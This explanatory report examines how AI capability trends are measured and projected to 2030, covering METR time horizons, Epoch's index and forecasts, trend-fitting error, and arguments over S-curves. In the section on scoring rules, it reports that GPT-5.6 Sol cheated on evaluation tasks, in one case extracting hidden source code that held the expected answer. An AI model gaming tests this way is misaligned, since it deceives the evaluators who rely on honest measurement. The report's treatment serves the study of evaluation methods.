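When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored roughly 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch declared the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had meanwhile replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores come from different versions of the test. Ho and colleagues had warned in 2025 that they were probably overestimating the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model still scored close to zero on them.

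METR is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had human timings for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. None takes more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new collection nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

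Near that limit, the horizon depends heavily on how the analyst does the calculation. METR recalculated the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Calculation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
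| Leaving out the public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model more successes shortened its horizon because of the shape of the curve. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve puts the horizon at longer task lengths, where METR has too few tasks to constrain it. The adjustment for errors is needed because the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, but the size of the adjustment is very uncertain. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models, though the results stayed within its wide margins of error.

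The choice of tasks makes an even larger difference. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as the original GPT-4's on the old collection of tasks and 61 times as long on the expanded one, because GPT-4's figure fell by 35 per cent and GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. METR considers the new collection better but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

Kinniment and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November 2026 update. Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended work. METR had also started to rely on small sets of difficult tasks. METR (2026) used five to assess Claude Opus 5.5 in September, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

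Adding longer tasks will not solve the problem all the way to 2030. Timing one skilled person's attempt at a 2,000-hour project takes about a year. Almost all projects of that size also require collaboration, which none of METR's original tasks did. METR admits it can't say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job entirely alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. No one has yet defined what the trend line measures at that length, so a forecast of a three-year horizon has no clear meaning.

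### Scoring rules and test set-ups

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the model's horizon is 11.3 hours. If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

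The usual rule makes sense for an employer, who gains nothing from a program that only appears to work. It is less suitable for estimating what a model could do if it tried to solve the task properly, because an attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show this. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion is sensible, but because it relies partly on the trend, a forecaster can't cite the model as new evidence that the trend has continued.

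Results also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. When METR ran the same tasks with a different harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Both changes were within the margin of error.

The effect was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test's neutral Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the second harness as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers. The Standard score is fairer for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do with software that suits it. A trend line needs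 the same harness throughout, because plotting older models' Standard scores next to Astra's 99.9 per cent would make an improvement in the surrounding software look like an improvement in the model.

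## Extending a trend to 2030

To project AI progress to 2030, a forecaster chooses a measured series and the years of it to use, fits a straight line to the logarithms of the values, and extends the line. The fitting and extending are mechanical, but the choice of series and years requires judgement and can change the answer several hundredfold.

### The series, the window and the line

A forecast has to extend a trend for the kind of work it is about, and a trend for programming is a poor guide to the future of lorry drivers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calculated time horizons for several kinds of work. Those for software, mathematics contests and science questions were doubling every two to six months, while the one for Tesla's self-driving system was doubling about every 20 months. METR found no kind of work in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.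 Between February 2026 and the start of 2030, a horizon would grow fivefold at the self-driving rate and more than 200-fold if it doubled every six months.

A trend fitted over a long period draws on more models, so one odd result matters less, but it's only useful if the pace has stayed the same throughout. A trend fitted over a short, recent period follows the current pace more closely but depends on a handful of models. *METR Time Horizons* emphasises the fast growth since 2024 but expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Anyone who expects the same slowdown can't simply extend the trend since 2024 to 2030.

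To fit the line, let t be each model's release date and y the base-2 logarithm of its horizon. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. Its slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where the bars mark averages. If t is in days, b is the number of doublings per day and 1/b is the doubling time. The models released near either end of the window have the most influence on the slope, because they are furthest from the average date.

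Two points are enough for a rough check of the doubling time. METR's horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is 6.5 doublings in about 32 months, or one every 150 days. METR's line since 2023 has a doubling time of 131 days because it is also fitted to the models in between.

### From 12 hours to 420 years

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, at almost exactly 12 hours. From that date to 1 January 2030 is 1,426 days. If d is the doubling time in days, the projected horizon is

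12 hours · 2^(1426/d)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three values of the doubling time d, one for each window. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the length of tasks as doubling roughly every four months, which gives a fourth value. A working year here is 2,000 hours.

| Basis | Doubling time | Doublings by 1 January 2030 | Projected horizon | Horizon reaches one working year |
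|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full series from 2019 | 196.5 days | 7.3 | about 1,800 hours (1 working year) | January 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 10.9 | about 23,000 hours (11 working years) | September 2028 |
| Four-month doubling | about 122 days | 11.7 | about 40,000 hours (20 working years) | July 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 16.1 | about 840,000 hours (420 working years) | November 2027 |

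The longest projection is more than 400 times the shortest, although all four start from the same model. METR can't measure any of these lengths. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone who appears to be on its staff acknowledges that METR can't accurately measure even Opus 4.6's real horizon.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) describes a horizon as an amount of serial human labour, meaning work done one step after another. By that definition, a task of 420 working years would fill about ten careers end to end. The bottom row therefore suggests that the measure will stop being useful well before 2030 if the recent pace continues.

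The dates in the last column differ much less than the lengths. The fastest and slowest trends reach a one-year horizon about 26 months apart. Forecasting when AI will reach a given level therefore produces a narrower range than forecasting its level on a given day. Dates are usually more useful to planners too, provided the level means something.

An error in the starting value has a limited effect on the forecast. METR's margins of error are often a factor of two in each direction. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours, every projected length halves and every date moves later by one doubling time, or three to six and a half months.

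The further a trend is extended, the more an error in the doubling time changes the forecast. METR calculated the table's first, second and fourth doubling times in January 2026, before it corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The correction affected earlier models less, so the true doubling times are probably slightly longer. If the shortest is 92 days instead of 88.6, the projected 420 years falls to about 280.

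The choice of tasks matters more. On METR's old collection of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days, which gives a 2030 horizon of 2.4 working years instead of 11. METR describes the new trend as 20 per cent faster, which makes a large difference when extended for four years. Even on the new collection, METR's margin of error for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives 2030 horizons of 62 and 2.8 working years respectively. METR's table gives no margin for the doubling time since 2024, the most dramatic of the three.

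A forecaster can also combine two rates. If the horizon keeps doubling every 88.6 days until the end of 2026 and then returns to the long-run pace of 196.5 days, it reaches just under four working years by 2030. Someone who believes in the recent acceleration but doubts it will last should expect something closer to this than to four centuries.

### What an index of 214 would mean

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a roughly straight line, so a forecaster can extend it without taking logarithms. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026 and estimated that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to Astra's 167 was closer to 16 points a year. At these rates, the best model would score about 214 to 220 at the start of 2030, three and a third years after Astra's score.

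The number has no meaning by itself, even though that range looks narrow. No existing test is difficult enough to correspond to 214. The method predicts that a model at that level would score nearly perfectly on every test researchers have given to AI so far.

Comparing the gaps between models is more informative. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, 41 points below Astra. If the trend holds, the best model of 2030 will score 47 to 53 points above Astra, so the next three and a third years will bring somewhat more improvement than the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra.

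The gap can also be crudely converted into time horizons. GPT-5 was about 24 points ahead of GPT-4 on the published index and 1.05 units ahead on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, so one unit is about 23 points. Their formula linking capability to task length implies that a gap of 47 to 53 points would multiply the time horizon by roughly 2,000 to 5,000. They fitted that formula to models from 2025 and earlier, and nobody knows whether it holds for models so much more capable.

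### "5,000 times more capable"

O'Neill and colleagues project that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. Their calculation is correct, but the factor of 5,000 measures growth in the length of tasks AI can complete with 80 per cent success, not growth in capability. That factor is 12.3 doublings, which at seven months each take the trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the spring of 2030.

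The forecast is easier to understand in its original unit, the length of task that AI can complete. METR originally estimated GPT-4's 50 per cent horizon at 5.4 minutes, and 80 per cent horizons were typically four to six times shorter, so GPT-4's was about a minute. Five thousand times that is two to three working weeks. The projection is therefore that by 2030, AI will succeed four times in five at software tasks that take a skilled person two or three weeks. That would matter a great deal to software companies. People can discuss whether it's likely, which they can't do with "5,000 times more capable" because capability has no agreed unit.

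Other measures give different multiples for the same models. On the Epoch index, the increase from 126 to between 214 and 220 is a factor of about 1.7. Describing this as "70 per cent more capable" would be equally meaningless, because the index's zero is arbitrary. At METR's doubling time since 2023, the task length for the best model of January 2030 would be more than 500,000 times GPT-4's. Any such multiple should come with the quantity it multiplies and the doubling time used to calculate it.

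### How quickly the error grows

Technology forecasters have a way of calculating how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied the costs of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock. If y is the logarithm, μ the drift and n the shock, then

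y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t)

The forecaster doesn't know μ, so she averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average τ years ahead. She can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year and accumulate, which contributes a variance of K²τ, where K² is the variance of one shock. Her estimate of the drift is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m, and she repeats that mistake in each of the τ years. This contributes K²τ²/m. Together,

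error variance ≈ K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The formula is approximate because real shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which the full model accounts for by predicting larger errors. Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened later. The size of the errors matched the theory well.

For a forecast four years ahead, τ is 4. The bracket is 4 + 16/3, or 9.3, with three past steps and 4 + 16/10, or 5.6, with ten. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 29 per cent larger with three steps than with ten. Not knowing the drift accounts for more than half the variance with three steps and less than a third with ten.

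The difference is much greater because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few steps. Suppose yearly growth appears to vary by half a doubling around its average. Under the simple model, a 95 per cent range based on ten steps extends by a factor of about six above and below the central forecast. With three steps, the factor is about 95, because three numbers can easily look more regular than the process that produced them.

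METR's window since 2023 contained about three yearly steps when Opus 4.6 came out, and its whole series about seven. Ten years of comparable horizons don't exist, and they might not help if they did, because the model uses a constant drift. If AI progress sped up in 2024, data from the ten years before would give a precise estimate of an outdated rate. Farmer and Lafond studied falling costs, not test results, so we can't tell from their 53 technologies how large K is for AI. But under their formula, a four-year forecast from three years of data needs a wide range even when the points lie neatly on a line.

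### Epoch's forecast of inputs and test scores

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, is one of the most detailed extrapolations. It starts with the inputs to AI development, which are training compute, investment, data, chips and electricity. For each input, Epoch measures recent growth, looks for anything that could interrupt it and assumes the growth will continue unless it finds a convincing obstacle. This approach has some track record, since extending the compute trend in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably well.

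Epoch starts with compute, arguing that better algorithms matter mainly because they let developers use more of it. Epoch calls this assumption a key uncertainty, since capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not the bottleneck.

To forecast capabilities, Epoch collects the record scores on each benchmark, rescales them so that random guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one, and fits an S-shaped curve that depends only on the date. Epoch adds a band that should contain 90 per cent of results, but the band reflects only the scatter of past scores and the uncertainty of the fit. Epoch acknowledges that the real uncertainty is higher.

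If these trends continue, the largest training runs of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ operations, 1,000 times as many as those of 2025. The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to complete one such run, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the report. The cluster needed in 2030 would cost over $100 billion. AI companies' revenue, which had been tripling every year, would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

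Extending several trends together can also show where they conflict. Epoch AI expects the compute for a single frontier training run to grow four- to fivefold a year, but the world's stock of leading AI chips to grow only 2.3-fold. In 2025, one such run occupied about 2.5 per cent of the stock. If both rates continued, a single run would occupy every leading AI chip in the world sometime between 2030 and 2032. Both trends can therefore continue until about 2030, but at least one has to change soon afterwards.

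Epoch's predictions about capabilities are deliberately modest. By 2030, it expects AI to write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn rough arguments into formal proofs and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. Scientists in many fields would have AI assistants as useful to them as coding assistants were to programmers in 2025, which might raise productivity in desk work by 10 to 20 per cent or more. Epoch expects few if any drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from 2025's AI tools, because trials and approval usually take about eight years.

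Epoch's report doesn't predict when AI will match people at every cognitive task. Its curves work only for tests on which scores have already begun to rise, because scores that are still zero don't show when the rise will start. Epoch's example of a task without visible progress was autonomously proving a substantial new mathematical theorem, which it thought AI might plausibly do before 2030.

AI has since progressed faster in mathematics than Epoch's dates suggested. The report said that AI could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027, but Astra had nearly solved its hardest tier by September 2026. The following month, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. If even a few of the important results are correct, the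 example of a task without progress is out of date after little more than a year.

Epoch expected AI to solve SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, in 2026, but a high score on it can't properly confirm that forecast. In February, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent, or about one in six of all the problems in the set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so their scores may partly reflect memory.

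Epoch projected that AI would reach the maximum score in 2027 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about eight hours. When METR compared two Claude models on four of these tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 per cent of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 per cent. METR's pass mark differs from the maximum score that Epoch used, so models may still have room to improve on the benchmark, but 2027 no longer looks optimistic.

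Revenue is also running ahead of the trend. OpenAI's revenue was over $20 billion a year in 2025, and in September 2026 Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. If that figure is right, OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in less than a year. Epoch's claims about drug approvals and scientists' productivity are still unresolved, and they depend more on institutions than on AI test scores.

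### Steinhardt's forecast from 2023

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, written three months after GPT-4's release, the machine-learning researcher Steinhardt (2023) tried to describe a typical large model of 2030. He distinguishes two ways of forecasting. A zeroth-order forecast adds whatever improvements feel reasonable to today's best system. A first-order forecast extends the measured rate of progress, then accounts for what might slow it down or speed it up. He recommends the second because people's sense of what is reasonable lags behind a fast-moving field.

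His median forecast for "GPT2030" has five parts:

1. It is better than people at specific tasks, including programming, hacking and mathematics.
2. It processes words five times as fast as a person thinks, and more expensive hardware arrangements could raise this to 125 times.
3. The computing power used to train it could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human-speed work.
4. Its copies share what they learn, which gives them 2,500 years' worth of human learning in a day.
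5. It learns from unfamiliar kinds of data, such as molecular structures and astronomical images, as well as from text and pictures.

The third figure shows how such an estimate works. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The computation used for training could therefore have generated about 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt assumes that people think at 500 tokens a minute, so this equals about 3,400 years of thought.

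He expected training runs of 10²⁸ operations in 2030, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Under the scaling law he used, the years of work grow with the square root of training compute, so they increase by a factor of about 180. GPT-3 was also four times larger than it should have been for its budget. Correcting for this brings the total to 2.5 million years, which he lowered to 1.8 million, mainly because the supply of data was uncertain.

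Epoch's later projection of 10²⁹ operations is ten times higher. By Steinhardt's reasoning, that would raise the total to nearly six million years. His range of 400,000 to 10 million includes that figure, but it covers only the middle half of the outcomes he thought possible, and he suspected it was too narrow.

Several of his statements about mathematics and research are already out of date. He cited a Metaculus forecast of 2028 for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. He guessed that GPT2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before needing a reset or outside guidance. Frontier models already complete tasks that take a person a working week, although METR measures this at a 50 per cent success rate, which is lower than the reliability he had in mind.

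Steinhardt also expected GPT2030 to run machine-learning experiments by itself while scientists chose the direction and judged the results. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed that in September it had reached something close to this, with a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI did its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The claim is weaker than what Steinhardt described, but it came more than three years before his date.

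One of Steinhardt's predictions is unusually easy to check. He gave a 50 per cent chance that GPT2030 would beat the median member of a university mathematics faculty at proving five randomly chosen theorems from a combinatorics journal, both in the share proved and in the time taken. Only an actual contest would settle it, but after the results of autumn 2026, 50 per cent looks far too low.

Most of the misses so far have underestimated progress. Even forecasters who deliberately extended trends to avoid this error underestimated progress in mathematics. This supports extending trends over zeroth-order forecasting, but only for work in which a computer can check the answer. Steinhardt expected slower progress in the physical world, where data cost more to collect. He gave a 40 per cent chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-model Ferrari by itself.

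## Why early data do not show where growth will slow

A common objection to projecting exponential growth out to 2030 is that nothing grows exponentially forever. An epidemic runs out of people to infect and a new product runs out of customers, so their growth follows an S-curve, or sigmoid. It speeds up until an inflection point, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" annoying but technically true. Whether it matters for 2030 depends on when the inflection point comes, and measurements taken before then contain very little information about that.

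### The mathematics of a ceiling

In exponential growth, a quantity y increases in proportion to its own size:

y' = k · y

Here y' is the increase per unit of time and k is the growth rate, which equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time. The simplest way to add a ceiling L is to let the growth rate shrink in proportion to y/L, so that it has lost a quarter of its value when y reaches a quarter of the ceiling. This gives the logistic equation:

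y' = k · (1 − y/L) · y

While y is far below L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and growth is practically exponential. To find the whole curve, let z = y/(L − y), the distance covered divided by the distance left. Differentiating z and substituting the logistic equation gives z' = k · z, so z grows exponentially from start to finish. Solving for y gives

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the moment at which y is half of L. It is also the inflection point, because k(1 − y/L)y is largest when y = L/2.

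Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, the length above which METR calls its measurements unreliable. If the ceiling is 100 hours, the growth rate is already 16 per cent below k. If the ceiling is 10,000 hours, the rate is only 0.16 per cent below k. METR's margin of error for the doubling time since 2023 is about 20 per cent either way, so even the larger effect would fall within it.

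The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and sets k so that, without a ceiling, the horizon would double every 131 days, the pace since 2023.

| Ceiling | Growth rate below k at the start | Time until inflection | Horizon after one year | Horizon after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 16% | 10 months | 57 hours | 100 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 1.6% | 26 months | 101 hours | 974 hours |
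| 10,000 hours | 0.16% | 40 months | 109 hours | about 7,800 hours |
| None | 0% | never | 110 hours | about 36,000 hours |

The values in the bottom three rows differ by no more than 10 per cent after one year, too little for any existing test to detect, but by a factor of 37 after four years. Even a 100-hour ceiling only halves the first year's result, a difference within METR's usual margin of error.

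### Different ceilings, identical beginnings

The logistic equation is also only one way for growth to slow. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, replace its bracket with a general damping function H(y), which starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. One of their examples is

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

With this function, growth is purely exponential until y reaches half the ceiling. Two curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 hours could therefore be identical up to 500 hours. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable, because an analyst couldn't determine which curve she was on even with infinitely many perfect measurements below that point.

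Three perfect measurements are enough to determine the growth rate, ceiling and inflection point of an ordinary logistic curve, but they determine the ceiling only because the analyst has assumed exactly how growth slows. If that assumption is wrong, the result is what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty". They simulated two epidemics, each in a population with a small group and a large one. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the simulations, but case numbers matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

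Real measurements also contain noise, which biases the fitted inflection point towards the date of the forecast. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fitted ceiling tends towards twice the current value. In one simulated outbreak, the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real one arrived. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows strongly from early on.

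Forecasters of "peak oil" have repeated this kind of error for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Others have since repeatedly predicted an imminent world peak, while production kept rising. Not all of them fitted S-curves directly, but they had more to work with than AI forecasters do, because they had long production records and were studying a resource that is certainly finite.

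Epidemics are another favourable case, because the size of the population limits how many people a disease can infect. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a peak in late October and 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 methods on outbreaks in Shanghai and six other Chinese provinces and cities. None predicted reliably before the inflection point. The logistic curve consistently underestimated the final size of the epidemic, while the Gompertz curve, a lopsided S that levels off more slowly, overestimated it every time.

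### An S-curve for METR's data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025. They report that METR had fitted an S-curve to its own earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future. The two groups used the same type of curve and overlapping data but disagreed about whether growth had already begun to slow, as can happen when the data are not enough to determine the inflection point.

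The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point in early June. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for models released around that date: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The fitted curve passes close to such points, so its height then was probably between an hour and a half and two hours, which puts the ceiling at three to four hours.

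METR had already published a longer horizon in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, when it put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Eleven days after that date, it added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the margin of error for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had also expanded its collection of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent. Adjusting for that change would lift the ceiling to about five to six hours, about half of Opus 4.6's central estimate.

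Cotra, who works at METR, had instead extended the exponential trend. In January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR's November measurements, on newer and longer tasks, reached about a working week, at the upper edge of her range.

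An Astral Codex Ten essay ranks the paper first in a "hall of fame" of misidentified S-curves. The runners-up are forecasts, repeated year after year, that solar power installations were about to level off, even as installations kept growing, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon flatten. The list includes only failed forecasts, so it doesn't show how often such forecasts fail. Still, these failures show that a trend's eventual slowdown is no reason to expect it to slow now.

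METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no evidence of a slowdown, and when only the left side of the curve is available, small changes in the data give "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. Ge and colleagues dispute the first reason, but the second holds even if they are right. It also means that METR can't use the data to show that any ceiling is far away.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

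METR fits its trend line by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues fit their S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives models with long horizons more influence on the fit.

Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 10 minutes, when METR measured about five, and overestimates GPT-5's 137 minutes by 20 per cent. The errors are 5 and 27 minutes, which square to 25 and about 750, so the miss on GPT-5 counts 30 times as much. If the errors are measured in logarithms instead, the miss on GPT-4 counts 14 times as much as the miss on GPT-5, because the curve is off by a factor of two for GPT-4 and only 1.2 for GPT-5.

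An S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons in minutes depends almost entirely on models from late 2024 and 2025, because the longest horizons get the most weight. Over so short a period, an exponential, a straight line and the middle of an S-curve look much alike. One reason to fit in minutes is that an employer cares how many hours of work a forecast is wrong by. But METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so the horizons with the most weight are also the least certain in minutes. Epoch AI used logarithms of METR's horizons instead when it tested whether AI progress had accelerated.

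Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they concede that the comparison isn't fair because METR wasn't trying to minimise that error. They also built a more flexible exponential model that could reproduce METR's curve almost exactly, yet its error was 2,875 because they had fitted it to AI models' success rates on individual tasks, not to the horizons. These errors mostly reflect what each curve was fitted to, so they are poor evidence about the true shape of AI progress.

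### Progress as a stack of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They split a model's ability into a base, which comes mainly from training on large amounts of data, and reasoning, the ability to work through a problem step by step, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The two multiply:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

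The two γs are constants, and base and reasoning each follow an S-curve. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

They also prove a general result about products of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If three components each grow at a rate of 1 until their own inflection point and hardly at all afterwards, their product grows at a rate of 3, then about 2, then about 1, and stops when the last component is exhausted. The product can grow enormously before that happens.

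In this theorem the growth rate can only fall, but METR's trend sped up around 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can allow for such a speedup because its reasoning term adds nothing until reasoning models exist. A new technique can therefore speed up overall growth even while the gains from an older one are shrinking.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to jets, with each taking over as the last approached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Anyone who extends the AI trend to 2030 is assuming that developers will keep finding new techniques and paying for them, which they have done so far but may not continue to do.

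Ge and colleagues say they aim to highlight the "fragility" of exponential forecasts. They don't claim to have shown that AI is about to plateau, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. But their conclusion goes further, describing growth as "plateauing or possibly linear", and the title of a later version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), drops the original question mark. Later measurements count against this stronger wording. In November, METR still found exponential improvement on tasks with automatically checkable answers, according to Newsroom America. The stacked model could still fit this finding if a new technique had arrived by then, but a model that can be adjusted to fit any new technique afterwards doesn't help predict the next one.

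Naam's figures on OpenAI's internal research work provide more support for a slowdown, but they cover only four months and a different kind of task.

### Curves that grow faster than exponentially

Early data are just as poor at showing whether growth is accelerating. If the horizon first doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the total time for any number of doublings is always less than 4/0.1, or 40 months. The formula therefore gives an infinite horizon in the spring of 2030 if the first doubling begins in December 2026. If each doubling takes only 5 per cent less time, the limit is 80 months. Yet the first three doublings take 10.8 months with the 10 per cent reduction, 11.4 with the 5 per cent reduction and 12 under plain exponential growth. No real horizon becomes infinite, so the formula must stop matching the data before the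 limit, just as an exponential must eventually.

METR tested a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and found that an exponential fitted much better. The test only covered models released up to March 2025, so it left out most of the evidence for the later acceleration.

One faster-than-exponential forecast has already proved too high. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, included a curve that put the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment on tdo's post. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes in February 2026. This is good evidence against that curve, but a slower one of the same shape could still fit.

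The doubling time in METR's results since 2024 is less than half that of the whole series, so the results don't follow a single exponential. Reasoning models are an obvious explanation, but the data don't show whether they caused a one-time shift to a faster steady pace or started an acceleration that is still going on.

Some of the change may come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier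 range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so their horizons must have grown faster in those years than their underlying ability.

That is probably not the full explanation, because growth did not slow once models had passed 30 minutes. The horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every 97 days. If Opus 4.6's horizon is instead 5.3 hours, the bottom of its margin of error, the doubling time is 144 days, still faster than the long-run pace. The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

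ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked for errors in the human times instead. Allowing for uncertainty in those times changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So the past slope is fairly secure, unless METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. That would make those tasks look too short and recent growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

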